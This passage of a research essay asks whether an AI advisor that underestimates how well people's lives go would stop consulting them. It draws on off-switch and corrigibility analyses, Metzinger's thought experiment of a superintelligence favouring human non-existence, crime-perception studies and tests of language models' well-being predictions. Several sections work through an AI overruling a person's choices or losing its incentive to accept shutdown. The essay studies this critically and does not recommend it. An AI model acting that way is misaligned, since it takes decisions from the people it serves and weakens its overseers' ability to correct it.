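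Assuming that people are roughly rational can also go wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which an AI inferred the preferences of people with various systematic biases. The biases themselves did much less damage than the AI's assumption that biased people merely make random errors. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because she cannot see a better one further off, and the AI wrongly infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good. These simulations tested AIs that miss a real bias. An AI that imagines a bias also has the wrong model of the person, but how much harm that does would need a separate test.

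### When asking looks pointless

An AI that acts for someone also has to decide whether to let her stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed this decision in *The Off-Switch Game* as a game between a human and a robot. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action's value to the human may be positive or negative, and she knows it better than the robot does. Switching off has a value of zero.

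A rational human in this game allows the action only if it benefits her. So when the robot expects the action to be beneficial overall, its gain from waiting is the average harm she would prevent across all possible cases, counting harmless cases as zero.

Suppose an AI manages a woman's job applications and could accept a post for her in another city, where it expects her life to rate 6. The expected benefit of accepting is 6 minus the AI's estimate of how her life rates now. The true benefit is normally distributed around that figure, with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the AI's expected gain from asking her first, compared with the better of accepting at once and doing nothing.

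| Estimate of her present life | Expected benefit of the move | Gain from asking if she never errs | Gain from asking if she sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.083 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.008 | −0.20 |

A low estimate of the woman's present life makes the move look better, so the AI sees less need to ask her. If she never errs, the gain from asking stays above zero, and the AI will still ask as long as asking has no downside. If asking had a downside equivalent to 0.05 points, perhaps because the employer wants a quick answer, an AI that rated her present life at 4 would accept without consulting her.

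Suppose her life is really at 7, so that the move would make her one point worse off on average. Asking her first is then worth 1.08 points more than accepting at once. The AI that puts her life at 5 calculates a gain of 0.083, about a thirteenth of the true figure. Its low estimate makes the move look attractive and also leads it to undervalue asking her.

The last column uses a model of human error from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. At the error level assumed here, the woman accepts 73% of moves that would improve her life by one point and 88% of those that would improve it by two. An AI that rates her present life at 6 still asks her. If it rates her life at 5 or 4, it goes ahead without asking, because it expects her to turn down too many good moves. But if her life is really at 7, asking her would leave her only 0.13 points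 worse off on average than staying put, while overruling her would leave her a whole point worse off.

An AI is sometimes right to overrule people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it is confident about where to go and the toddler is a poor judge. An AI with a low enough estimate of an adult's life and judgement would treat her the same way.

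Uncertainty gives an AI some reason to ask people rather than override them. If the AI that puts the woman's life at 5 doubled its standard deviation to 2, its gain from asking her, assuming she never errs, would rise from 0.083 to 0.40, as much as if it had put her life at 6. But developers can't simply make an AI as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI with too little confidence in its own judgement is less useful to the people it serves.

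An AI's opinion of people's judgement also affects how much it learns from them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that tries to infer a person's preferences from her orders. The paper proves that the best possible robot follows every order only if the person is perfectly rational. The more random this robot takes her orders to be, the more it relies on its prior beliefs about what she wants. A simpler robot, which looks only for the preferences that best explain the orders, behaves the same way whatever level of randomness it assumes.

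They also simulated robots that had the wrong list of things people care about. With irrelevant items on the list, the robot was more obedient than it needed to be, but it still learned to do better than one that followed every order. With items missing, it disobeyed too often, and could do worse than the obedient robot. An AI that judged lives by income and health, and left out friendship and faith, might make this mistake about a poor but close-knit town. It would underestimate how good life is there and then treat the residents' decision to stay as irrational. (Whether language models weigh such things as people do is a matter for measurement.)

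Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey the first ten orders while tracking how often it would have chosen the same actions. If its choices differ too often from the orders, its list is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, this check improved the results of robots whose lists were missing items and did not harm the others. An advisor could run a similar check by seeing how many of a person's ordinary choices would count as mistakes under its model.

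It may be safer if the requirement for consent does not depend on the AI's estimates. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed that errors in a robot's model of human preferences can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. He argues for considering systems whose obedience depends on fewer parts being correct, such as one small component that developers have verified. A fixed rule against accepting a job without the woman's agreement would protect her even if the AI's estimate of her life were badly wrong.

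An accurate AI won't necessarily defer to people either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) considers humans and AIs who each know things the other doesn't. In one example, an AI has code for deleting files. Only the AI knows whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, and only the human knows which system is running. Running the old code on the wrong system does little harm, but running the new code on the wrong system could crash the computer. The expected payoff is 1 if the AI always asks first, and 1.75 if it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code.

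Garber and colleagues also proved that an AI with all the human's information never needs to defer to her, even if she is perfectly rational. In the job example, the woman knows how her life feels, and the AI has to learn this from her. If it decides that her reports are uninformative, it will treat itself as better informed than she is and see no reason to ask.

### Benevolent artificial anti-natalism

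*Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (Metzinger, 2017) describes an AI that has come to distrust everyone's attachment to life. Anti-natalists believe that coming into existence is bad, and usually conclude that people should stop having children. Metzinger, a philosopher, calls his scenario a "cognitive tool" for thinking about the ethics of AI. He says it is not a prediction and assigns it no probability.

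In the scenario, a superintelligence surpasses people in every field, including ethics, and fully respects their interests. It discovers that conscious creatures suffer far more than they realise, and that the good in their lives almost never even balances out the bad. They cannot see this because evolution has given them what Metzinger calls an existence bias, which makes them do almost anything to keep living.

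The superintelligence then notices an asymmetry between suffering and joy. Suffering brings an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control, and most people already think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a happy person happier. The AI infers that people value reducing suffering more than increasing happiness, although they don't realise it. Since it also knows that nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. Metzinger imagines it gently trying to convince people of this, and predicts that they would declare war on it.

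Existence bias is a shared error like the one the AI suspected in the town, except that everyone has it and it always skews judgment in the same direction. If a woman protests that she is glad to be alive, the superintelligence can attribute this to the bias, and in Metzinger's story it has good scientific grounds for doing so. A language model that had picked up the same belief from gloomy text would dismiss her protest just as easily without those grounds.

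Metzinger accepts that his premise about how much creatures suffer might be false, or that people might make it false by improving their own lives through meditation, new drugs or brain technology, perhaps with the AI's help. He calls this alternative Scenario 2, but adds that wild animals would still suffer.

Lukas Gloor published *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to reduce suffering. He sees merit in the idea of existence bias and many reasons to give suffering priority, but he objects that the scenario leaves out what the AI's creators told it to do. If they told it to infer people's values from their actual choices, it could never conclude that people are biased. If they told it to work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, it would have to choose among many ways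 of resolving their inconsistencies, and its conclusion would partly reflect its creators' choices.

Gloor also objects that the scenario covers only suffering and happiness, and leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning. He suggests asking whether the AI could persuade people by honest argument alone. If it couldn't, people might reasonably trust their own judgement over the instructions the AI's creators gave it.

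We can test how much the conclusion depends on the facts by changing them while keeping the moral view fixed. Suppose an average future life contains either 60 units of joy and 40 of suffering, or the reverse. If we score a life by subtracting suffering from joy, the first scores 20, which favours creating such lives, and the second scores −20, which counts against it.

| How the AI scores a life | Joy 60, suffering 40 | Joy 40, suffering 60 |
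|---|---|---|
| Joy minus suffering | +20 | −20 |
| Joy minus twice the suffering | −20 | −80 |
| Suffering only | −40 | −60 |

The facts decide the matter only in the first row. An AI that counted only suffering would oppose creating even a life with 99 units of joy and 1 of suffering, so correcting its pessimistic beliefs would not change its position. Metzinger leaves open whether his AI would give suffering absolute or only relative priority, but that choice could matter more than the AI's discovery about how much people suffer.

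An AI that gives human lives a negative score would not necessarily favour ending births, because it might be able to improve future lives. If it could reduce suffering from 60 units to 5 and leave joy at 40, the first rule would give +35 and the second +30. Only an AI using the rule that ignores joy would still prefer that nobody be born.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes philosophical pessimism, which holds that existence is bad by its nature, from empirical pessimism, which holds that life is very bad for largely contingent reasons, such as poverty, violence and disease. Torres leans toward empirical pessimism and thinks suffering counts for more than happiness, but does not conclude that extinction would be better. Torres favours the view that extinction is bad only insofar as dying out causes suffering or cuts lives short.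 Others think it would also be bad because of the future that would be lost. People can therefore agree that life is going badly and still disagree about whether humanity should continue.

Most people who think extinction would be better still oppose forcing it on anyone. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only through people choosing not to have children. To justify imposing its conclusion, an AI would also have to assume that people's refusal doesn't matter in itself. Models that score only outcomes build in this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her, and they acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet capture self-determination.

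## Studies of people: whether a darker view of society goes with support for harsher measures

Researchers have studied how beliefs about society relate to policy preferences for much longer in people than in language models. People underestimate how well others are doing, like the imagined advisor who mistakes a 7 for a 5. Those who think crime is rising tend to want harsher punishment, but correcting that belief in experiments usually doesn't change their views on punishment.

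### Guessing how happy others are

The polling company Ipsos asked people in a range of countries to guess what share of their compatriots call themselves "very happy" or "rather happy". Our World in Data's *Collective pessimism and our inability to guess the happiness of others* (2017) compares these guesses with people's own answers in the World Values Survey. The average guess was too low in every country. South Koreans guessed 24%, but the reported share was 90%. Canadians and Norwegians guessed highest, at 60%, which is still below the reported share in Hungary, the least happy country in the comparison, at 69%. Americans guessed about 50%, but the reported share was about 90%, according to Mother Jones' *Are We Too Pessimistic About Happiness?* (2019). In a more recent survey of 29 countries, Ipsos (2026) found that 74% of people say they are happy.

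Some of the gap may come from uncertainty about percentages. People who don't know the answer tend to avoid the ends of the scale, so they guess too low for large shares and too high for small ones. The World Economic Forum's *Most people around the world are overly pessimistic* (2017) reports, for example, that Danes and Norwegians guessed a teenage birth rate of 8%, when the true rates were 0.4% and 0.6%. Such hedging could turn 90% into 60% even if people weren't gloomy about others. It can't explain a guess of 24%, or why South Koreans thought 39% of their compatriots would rate their own health as good when 80% did.

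Alternatively, the guesses may be right and people may exaggerate their own happiness. Our World in Data objects that people would then have to misreport their own happiness while assuming that others are honest. It adds that friends' ratings of a person's happiness correlate with the person's own, but a correlation doesn't show that the average self-rating is accurate.

Our World in Data favors the explanation that people tend to be positive about themselves and negative about strangers. Its *Optimism and Pessimism* describes psychologist Martin Seligman's suggestion that we feel more optimistic about our own lives because we control them, while we don't control the fate of the nation. A language model has no life of its own to judge more kindly. If Seligman is right, its descriptions of people could still be too pessimistic, but for a different reason, such as negative news in its training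 text.

### Television and the "mean world"

In the 1970s, the communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues began to study whether television gives viewers a distorted picture of society, an effect they called cultivation. Crime was at least ten times as common in prime-time programmes as in real life, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*. The textbook *A First Look* reports that heavy viewers thought 5% of people worked in law enforcement, while light viewers thought 1% did. Heavy viewers were also more suspicious of other people's motives, an outlook Gerbner called "mean world syndrome".

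The association between watching television and having a darker view of society is real but small. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2021), in *Television, Continuity, and Change*, combined 3,842 results from 406 separate samples and found an average correlation of 0.107, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Morgan and Shanahan had earlier found 0.09 in *Two Decades of Cultivation Research*. In *Cultivation and social media* (2023), Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan found 0.123 for social media, with larger effects when studies looked at specific types of content. If people were divided into heavier-viewing and lighter-viewing halves and their answers were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.107 would mean that about 53% of the heavier viewers had a darker view than the median person, compared with 47% of the lighter viewers.

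Even this small difference may not come from television. A dangerous neighbourhood could make people afraid and also keep them at home in front of the screen. Studies that follow the same people for years would help separate these explanations, and A First Look notes that the field lacks them. On the other hand, nearly everybody watches some television, so comparing heavy with light viewers could miss an effect that both groups share.

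Cultivation researchers have also argued that heavy television viewing encourages restrictive views about personal freedoms, women's roles and minority rights. Such an effect would be closer to the paternalism at issue with AI advisors. But viewers may learn from crime dramas that the world is dangerous and, separately, that tough policemen are the answer. They would then hold gloomy beliefs and harsh preferences without having derived one from the other.

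### Gloom about crime and support for drastic measures

Researchers have compared beliefs about society with the facts most often for crime. Lopez and Graham (2026) report in *Perception and Reality* that an average of 69% of Americans told Gallup between 2005 and 2024 that crime had risen over the previous year, although it fell in nearly all of those years. The public does notice some changes, since the share had dropped from 89% in 1992 to 42% in 2001 as crime declined. People are also gloomier about crime in places they don't know. In an August 2025 AP-NORC poll, *Most say crime is a major problem in America's cities* (2025), two-thirds called crime a major problem in the country, but only about a fifth said the same of their own community.

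A darker view of society doesn't reliably lead to support for drastic measures. In the AP-NORC poll, eight in ten respondents saw crime as a major problem in large cities. Fifty-five percent found it acceptable for the military and the National Guard, a reserve force, to assist local police, but few supported a federal takeover of police departments. Ipsos' *Where Americans stand on crime in cities* likewise reports that most Americans in both parties consider crime in cities unacceptably high, but that relatively few support sending in the National Guard.

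Party loyalty predicts support for the Guard much better. The Marshall Project's *Are Americans Worried About Crime?* (2025) describes what happened when Donald Trump returned to the presidency, declared a "crime emergency" in Washington and sent in federal officers. In 2024, 90% of Republicans had said that crime was rising nationally. By October 2025 just over half did, although murder had been falling since 2023. Yet around 80% of Republicans supported the deployments, compared with 5% of Democrats, who had become somewhat more likely to say that crime was rising. If we can compare the two polls, roughly a quarter of Republicans or more wanted troops in the cities without believing that crime was going up. (They may have thought it was falling but still far too high.)

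Lopez and Graham analysed about 7,500 answers from 2009 to 2021 and found signs that beliefs about crime reflect a more general mood. People who approved of the president had 55% lower odds of saying that crime was rising nationally, and people who thought it was a good time to find a job had 30% lower odds. The odds were 16% higher for each step toward conservatism on a five-point scale. Party made no significant difference once they accounted for economic views and other factors. That seems to conflict with the Marshall Project's account, but the partisan gap reverses when the presidency changes hands, so the effect of party could partly cancel out over a period that includes both Barack Obama's presidency and Trump's first term, with presidential approval capturing the rest. Lopez and Graham also warn that some people may approve of the president because they think crime is down, rather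 than the reverse.

### Correcting the belief

An experiment can show whether the belief causes the preference, because researchers randomly choose who receives the correct information. In *Perceptions of Crime and Punitive Attitudes*, Landry (2018) showed each of 1,212 Americans one of three graphs. One showed the long fall in violent crime since 1980, another showed only the rise from 2014 to 2016, and the third showed fish catches in New York State. Participants then answered five questions on topics such as the death penalty and the length of prison sentences, and Landry combined the answers into an index of punitiveness.

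In the group that saw the fish, people who thought crime had risen were clearly more punitive. Each step on a four-step scale from "decreased a lot" to "increased a lot" went with an extra 0.71 points on the punitiveness index, after adjusting for party, ideology, age, gender, race and income. The crime graphs changed what people believed about crime but hardly affected their punitiveness. Compared with the fish group, people who saw the long fall scored 0.06 points higher and those who saw the recent rise scored 0.12 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and people who had been wrong about the trend responded no more strongly than the rest.

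Landry's experiment could have missed a modest effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the falling-crime graph on punitiveness runs from about −0.37 to +0.48. If the whole correlation between beliefs and punitiveness were causal, moving beliefs by a full step would have lowered punitiveness by 0.71, which the interval excludes. Moving them by half a step would have lowered it by 0.35, which is just inside the interval.

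*The Stability of Criminal Justice Policy Views* (Esberg, Mummolo and Westwood, 2020) had far more participants, with over 11,000 across six experiments. In the first three, the researchers told some participants that the American homicide rate had fallen from 5.5 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 4.9 in 2015. The others read about a European football match. The table shows how many in each experiment then knew that the rate had fallen.

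| Experiment | Participants | Correct without the figures | Increase from giving the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,571 | 44% | 46 points |
| 2 | 1,942 | 18% | 55 points |
| 3 | 4,242 | 23% | 42 points |

Despite these very large changes in belief, Esberg and colleagues found almost no change in attitudes to the death penalty, mandatory minimum sentences, trying juveniles as adults or a range of other policies. In the first experiment, people who had seen the figures were about 8 percentage points less likely to plan to buy a gun, but this effect did not appear in the next two experiments.

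The fourth experiment added a statement opposing tough sentencing from a popular senator of the participant's own party, Elizabeth Warren or Mitch McConnell. The statement changed no policy views, even when the senator argued that falling crime made the tough policies less necessary. In the fifth, Esberg and colleagues told participants that most people of their own race, gender and party disagreed with them about mandatory minimums. Neither this nor the crime figures had a detectable effect alone, but together they led about 6% of participants to change their opinion. Having people write an argument for the side they opposed was the most effective method, changing about 14% of opinions. Adding the crime figures made little difference.

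These results don't prove that beliefs about how bad things are never matter. The correction was about the trend, and someone who learns that homicides fell by 11% may still think that a rate of 4.9 per 100,000 is appalling. An AI advisor's baseline estimate is about the level, meaning how good or bad people's lives are now, so an experiment that moved people's beliefs from "most people here are miserable" to "most people here are content" would be a closer test.

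Good news can also support opposite conclusions. Esberg and colleagues point out that people who learn crime is falling may decide that tough policies are no longer needed, or that they are working. In *Mind the Gap*, Ardanaz, Corbacho and Ruiz-Vega (2014) report an experiment in Bogotá, where homicides had dropped substantially. People who learned of the drop felt safer and trusted the police more. If some participants relax and others credit the police, average support for tough policies can stay the same even though individual views change.

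### When information does change minds

Some corrections have changed policy preferences. Landry describes a 1998 experiment in which the political scientist Martin Gilens told people that crime had fallen for seven years in a row and was at its lowest since 1974. They became less supportive of spending more on prisons. The experiment had only about 400 participants and one policy question, so chance may account for some of the difference from later results. But Gilens's message also told people that crime was unusually low, in addition to saying that it had fallen.

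Homicides in Panama rose steeply until 2009 and then fell, so researchers could truthfully show some people a graphic of the rise and others a graphic of the fall. A third group saw neither. Everyone then divided ten coins among ways of reducing crime. People who saw the rise gave more coins to punishment and fewer to social programmes than the third group did, while people who saw the fall gave no more to social programmes. The effect of seeing the rise was about four times as large among people who rarely followed the news. Landry's graph of rising crime had no such effect, perhaps because Americans had already heard so much about crime.

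Esberg and colleagues notice that in earlier research, information tends to change preferences when it is about the policy itself, which may explain more of the disagreement. Telling people how much schools spend changes their support for school spending, and telling them who benefits from the estate tax changes their support for it. Facts about wrongful convictions reduce support for the death penalty. A result from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, fits this pattern. When its researchers corrected people's overestimates of police violence, support for anti-crime measures based on policing went up.

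We should expect this pattern if, as in the decision theory, the baseline mostly cancels out when people compare policies. A voter who learns that homicides are down may have learned nothing that helps her choose between longer sentences and better drug treatment, whereas one who changes her mind about police brutality has learned something about what more policing would do. If so, the participants who accepted the crime figures and kept their opinions weren't necessarily irrational.

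Corrections also wear off. In *Reducing Bias in Citizens’ Perception of Crime Rates*, Larsen and Olsen (2020) mailed Danes accurate information about burglary and tracked beliefs in a survey of 4,895 people. The mailing substantially reduced misperceptions for several weeks, but the pessimism eventually returned. Larsen and Olsen suggest that people would need a continual supply of correct figures.

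### Why a model might respond differently

Anger and fear about crime go with support for different policies. *Anger Versus Fear About Crime* reports that fearful people supported a wide range of approaches to social problems, while angry people wanted more spending on fighting crime and opposed spending on social assistance. Johnson (2009), in *Anger About Crime and Support for Punitive Criminal Justice Policies*, found that both Black and white Americans favoured harsh policies more the angrier they were about crime. Two people who agree about how bad crime is could therefore support different policies.

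People's answers about crime may also reflect personal experience and party loyalty. Lopez and Graham found that the odds of saying national crime was up rose by about 30% with each additional type of crime a household had suffered. John Roman, a researcher at the University of Chicago, told the Marshall Project that a growing number of Americans answer questions about crime in a way that signals support for their party. Esberg and colleagues tested for insincere answers by paying some participants 25 cents for being right. Errors fell by only about five percentage points, so most people seem to have believed what they said.

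A language model has no personal stake in crime or party politics, but it learns from text by people who do. If writers who describe a country as collapsing usually also demand a crackdown, a model could learn to produce the two together. Its gloomy estimates would then go with harsh recommendations, as they do in Landry's correlations, and giving it the correct statistics might not change the recommendations.

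A model might also be more responsive to facts than people are. Esberg and colleagues suggest that voters often don't work out what a new statistic implies for policy because they have little to gain from doing so. A minister who consults an AI advisor is asking it to do that work. An advisor that did it well would revise its advice once a mistaken estimate was corrected, but until then it would be more likely than the average voter to recommend a bad policy because of it.

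## Measurements of what language models believe about human well-being

The language models tested so far are not consistently pessimistic about people's lives. In the most direct test, four models predicted the life satisfaction of people in 64 countries. On average, one guessed about a point too low, two came close, and one guessed slightly too high. Their errors for particular countries and circumstances were often larger and went in both directions.

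### Predicting how satisfied 64,000 people are

In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) used World Values Survey answers from 1,000 people in each country. They put each person's age, country, income, health, religious habits and other details into a short profile, from which a language model predicted how satisfied that person was with life. For comparison, they fitted two regression models to four-fifths of the real answers and used them to predict the rest.

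The regressions' predictions differed from people's actual answers by 1.37 points on average. The language models, which had no access to the survey's answers about life satisfaction, were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points. The largest gap between the two methods, 0.43 points, is about as big as the effect of losing a job or getting married.

These figures don't show the direction of the errors, so a model could be off by 1.6 points without being pessimistic. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports the average answers, which do show it.

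| Model | Average prediction | Difference from the survey average (7.01) | Difference if the survey scale started at 0 (6.68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.93 | −0.08 | +0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.95 | −0.06 | +0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.34 | +0.33 | +0.66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.00 | −1.00 | −0.67 |

The survey used a scale from 1 to 10, but the researchers asked the models for a number from 0 to 10. The last column adjusts for this by stretching the survey answers evenly over the longer scale, which lowers their average from 7.01 to 6.68. Only Gemma is too pessimistic on both comparisons, and only Claude is too optimistic on both.

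Even Gemma makes a smaller error than the imagined advisor who mistakes a 7 for a 5. In that example, the advice switched to the drastic overhaul at an estimate of 5.7, so an advisor with Gemma's average of 6.0 would still recommend the modest programme.

### Too high in Ethiopia, too low in Mexico

An accurate global average can hide large errors that cancel out. The researchers estimated how much life satisfaction in each country differed from that in the United States among people with similar incomes, health and other characteristics. In the survey, countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it. The models' predicted differences were mostly within half a point of zero, and Llama's stayed within 0.2.

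The models overrated people's satisfaction in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya. Claude predicted that people there were about as satisfied as comparable Americans, or more so. The models underrated satisfaction in Latin American countries such as Mexico and Colombia, where people report being happier than their circumstances would suggest. GPT, Llama and Claude made their largest errors for Ethiopia, while Gemma, whose guesses were generally low, made its largest for Mexico.

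The models' errors look more like those of someone who assumes that similar people live similarly well everywhere. If the models had simply absorbed bad news about poor countries, we would expect them to underrate Ethiopia. Errors like these might lead an advisor to do too little for Ethiopians and be too ready to replace what Mexicans already have.

All four models also tended to make larger errors in countries with lower incomes, less internet access and more inequality. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this to training text that comes mostly from rich, well-connected countries. One of their results supports this explanation. Income makes more difference to life satisfaction in less developed countries, but the models gave it about the same weight everywhere. Part of the pattern could still arise without a gap in the training text, because the models rarely predict very low scores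 and so their errors are larger wherever many people are very dissatisfied.

Telling a model the facts can improve its estimates. When the researchers told Claude that average life satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions, its estimates for the four African countries fell below the American level and became more accurate, though they were still too high. But its errors also changed in Latin America, which the added sentence had not mentioned. Anyone who corrected a pessimistic baseline estimate this way would need to check whether other estimates had changed.

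### What the models think makes a life go well

A model can estimate the average person's life satisfaction accurately but underestimate it for people in particular circumstances. All four models overestimated how much unemployment and poor health lower life satisfaction. Someone who has just lost her job may well ask an AI for advice, and a model that overestimates how bad her life has become may recommend a bigger change than she needs.

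The models also underestimated how strongly life satisfaction correlates with a sense of freedom and control over one's life. An advisor with this belief would underestimate the harm of taking decisions out of people's hands, so its advice could be paternalistic even if it correctly estimated how satisfied people are now. However, the survey only shows a correlation, and some people may feel free because they are satisfied. The models also treated education as a strong influence on life satisfaction, but it makes little difference after accounting for income, health and marital status.

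Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that the models rely on the associations words have in text, where education often stands for success. They tested this in a preregistered experiment, publishing their plan before analysing the data. They wrote fake research papers in which, for example, listening to unicorn voices raised life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion lowered it. They gave the models these papers and had them predict the life satisfaction of people with one of these habits, or with one of five habits that the papers never mentioned. The new habits, such as befriending creatures that speak riddles, were worded to move gradually from one original habit to the other.

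GPT, Gemma and Llama generalized the claims to the new habits. Their predictions changed smoothly along the path, and the direction reversed when the researchers swapped which habit was presented as good. Fake papers about unrelated inventions had no such effect. Claude's predictions shifted in the same direction, but the shift was not statistically significant.

The researchers conclude that the models follow linguistic similarity rather than conceptual understanding. The experiment gives weaker support for ruling out conceptual understanding, since a person who knew only those two findings about magical companions might guess in much the same way. But it does show how a pessimistic claim about one group could affect a model's estimates for similar groups. A model given many grim accounts of delivery work might also lower its estimates of well-being for couriers or taxi drivers, whom the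 accounts never mentioned.

### Missing the most dissatisfied people

Newer models still underestimate how much well-being varies between people. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, repeated the prediction task with six recent models and 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories, this time using the survey's own scale. Among people with similar incomes, the models' predictions varied less than the real answers: 24% less for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 60% less for GPT-5.6 Luna.

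Predictions that vary too little can miss very unhappy people even when the average is right. If people's answers were normally distributed around 7 with a standard deviation of 2.2, close to the survey's, about 6% of people would score 3 or below. With a standard deviation of 0.9, close to GPT's and Claude's, only about one person in 20,000 would. Real answers aren't exactly normally distributed, but Powdthavee found that the models often misjudged how many people have very low or very high scores. They were better at identifying which income groups these people belong to. An advisor relying on such predictions might overlook people who need urgent help, rather than see a crisis everywhere.

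Each model gave one best guess per person, and best guesses leave out variation that the profile can't explain. The regressions' predictions also varied too little for this reason. The narrow spread therefore doesn't prove that a model believes hardly anyone is miserable. Asking a model directly what share of people score 3 or below would test that belief better.

### One person, a population and the future

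Both studies measure a model's estimate for one described person at a time. Averaging thousands of these estimates may give a different result from asking the model how satisfied Ethiopians are. A model trained on the survey's report might give the correct national figure but not use it when predicting individuals' satisfaction. It could also predict individuals' satisfaction well but misjudge the population's, as people do when they call themselves happy but guess that most of their compatriots are not.

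This may help explain why the models in Lopez-Sola and colleagues' study rated the world as less good and less safe than people do. A model could rate the world poorly overall and still predict that a healthy young woman in Brazil is satisfied with her life. A minister planning a national programme needs the estimate for the population, while the woman needs the one for herself.

For questions about people's present well-being, a survey is a better source than a language model. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that models should not replace people's own reports of their well-being, partly because doing so could undermine human agency.

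A model could correctly rate people's current well-being at 7 but expect it to fall to 5 within a decade. That expected decline would support urgent action much better than a low but stable score. Neither study collected such forecasts. Any tendency to estimate probabilities too high or too low would also affect a model's forecasts.

Powdthavee came closer to measuring a model's prediction of what a change would do. He gave each of 2,000 profiles all ten possible income levels in turn and kept everything else the same. Claude Sonnet 5's predictions rose by 0.154 points per level, or about 1.4 points from the lowest income to the highest. This difference isn't quite a forecast of what extra money would do for someone, because a person who has always been rich may differ from one who has just received a raise.

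### Choosing between life stories

Value learning also requires an AI to know what people want. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* by giving Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same pairs of fictional life stories and asking which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story covers a whole life in a few paragraphs. One follows a folk musician who tours with her brothers, never marries, spends her money on cowboy boots and dies of meningitis. The researchers randomly varied details such as income, hardship at work and age at death, which ranged from 60 to 90. They tested the model before publishing the human results, so it could not have learned the answers from them.

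The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. Two people who saw the same pair of stories agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and about 68% when it reasoned first. Its agreement rate is higher partly because it is more consistent than people, who picked the same life only 74% of the time when they saw the same pair again four weeks later. After adjusting for this inconsistency, the researchers estimate that the model chose the life most people truly prefer in 86% of pairs, or 92% with reasoning. Both estimates have a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

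The model was less accurate about how much people would give up for a particular benefit. The study's estimates imply that when GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it valued a longer life, relative to income, about 45% more than people did. When it reasoned first, it valued a longer life about 127% more. It valued avoiding hardship at work 31% less than people did when it answered immediately and 75% more when it reasoned. Only the 127% difference was statistically significant. If people would give up 10% of their income for a slightly longer life, the reasoning model would give up about 23%. As an advisor, it might press people to sacrifice too much for their health, even if it thought their lives were going well.

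Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an AI can't infer what people want from their behaviour without making some assumptions about them. These results suggest that a language model could supply useful assumptions. But Abdel Haq and colleagues also estimate that, in an average pair of lives, 20% of people truly prefer the one the majority rejects. An AI therefore can't assume that everyone shares the majority's preference. Giving the model a person's age, family situation and attitudes to money, work and longevity did not meaningfully improve its predictions, so an AI would still have to ask people what they prefer. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model has learned what people want or only the biases in how they choose.

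The choices between life stories can't show whether the model is pessimistic. If it rated every life two points too low, it would still choose the same story from each pair.

### Winning and losing small amounts of money

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The answers were nearly the opposite of what we would expect if gloomy training text gave models a simple negativity bias, which would make bad events weigh more heavily than good ones in their judgements.

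When the nine chat models rated one outcome at a time, eight rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated wins of £6 to £12 at almost +50, the top of the scale, but losses of the same size at only about −26. The ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, showed this pattern only above about £2. People doing the same task rate gains and losses about equally, and when they choose between bets, they usually weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain.

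The asymmetry largely disappeared when the models had to choose between a gamble and a certain amount. In these choices, losses counted 0.88 to 1.59 times as much as gains, depending on the model. Five of the nine chat models took at least 94% of the gambles with a higher expected value than the certain amount, and at most 10% of those with a lower one. The choices gave little sign of the willingness to gamble to avoid losses that could make a pessimistic advisor reckless, although the stakes were tiny. The ratings also changed when two of the models rated all the amounts in a single list, becoming almost proportional to the money. One model no longer favoured gains, and the other rated losses slightly more strongly than gains.

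Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, showed the same asymmetry as chat models, rating a £5 win at about +41 and a £5 loss at about −32. Post-training, in which people tend to reward agreeable answers, may therefore not fully explain the asymmetry. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the models may have picked up the positive skew of human language, which Dodds and colleagues measured in word ratings. Marks and Vollberg treat the base-model result as preliminary because it comes from a single model that they tested earlier with slightly different prompts.

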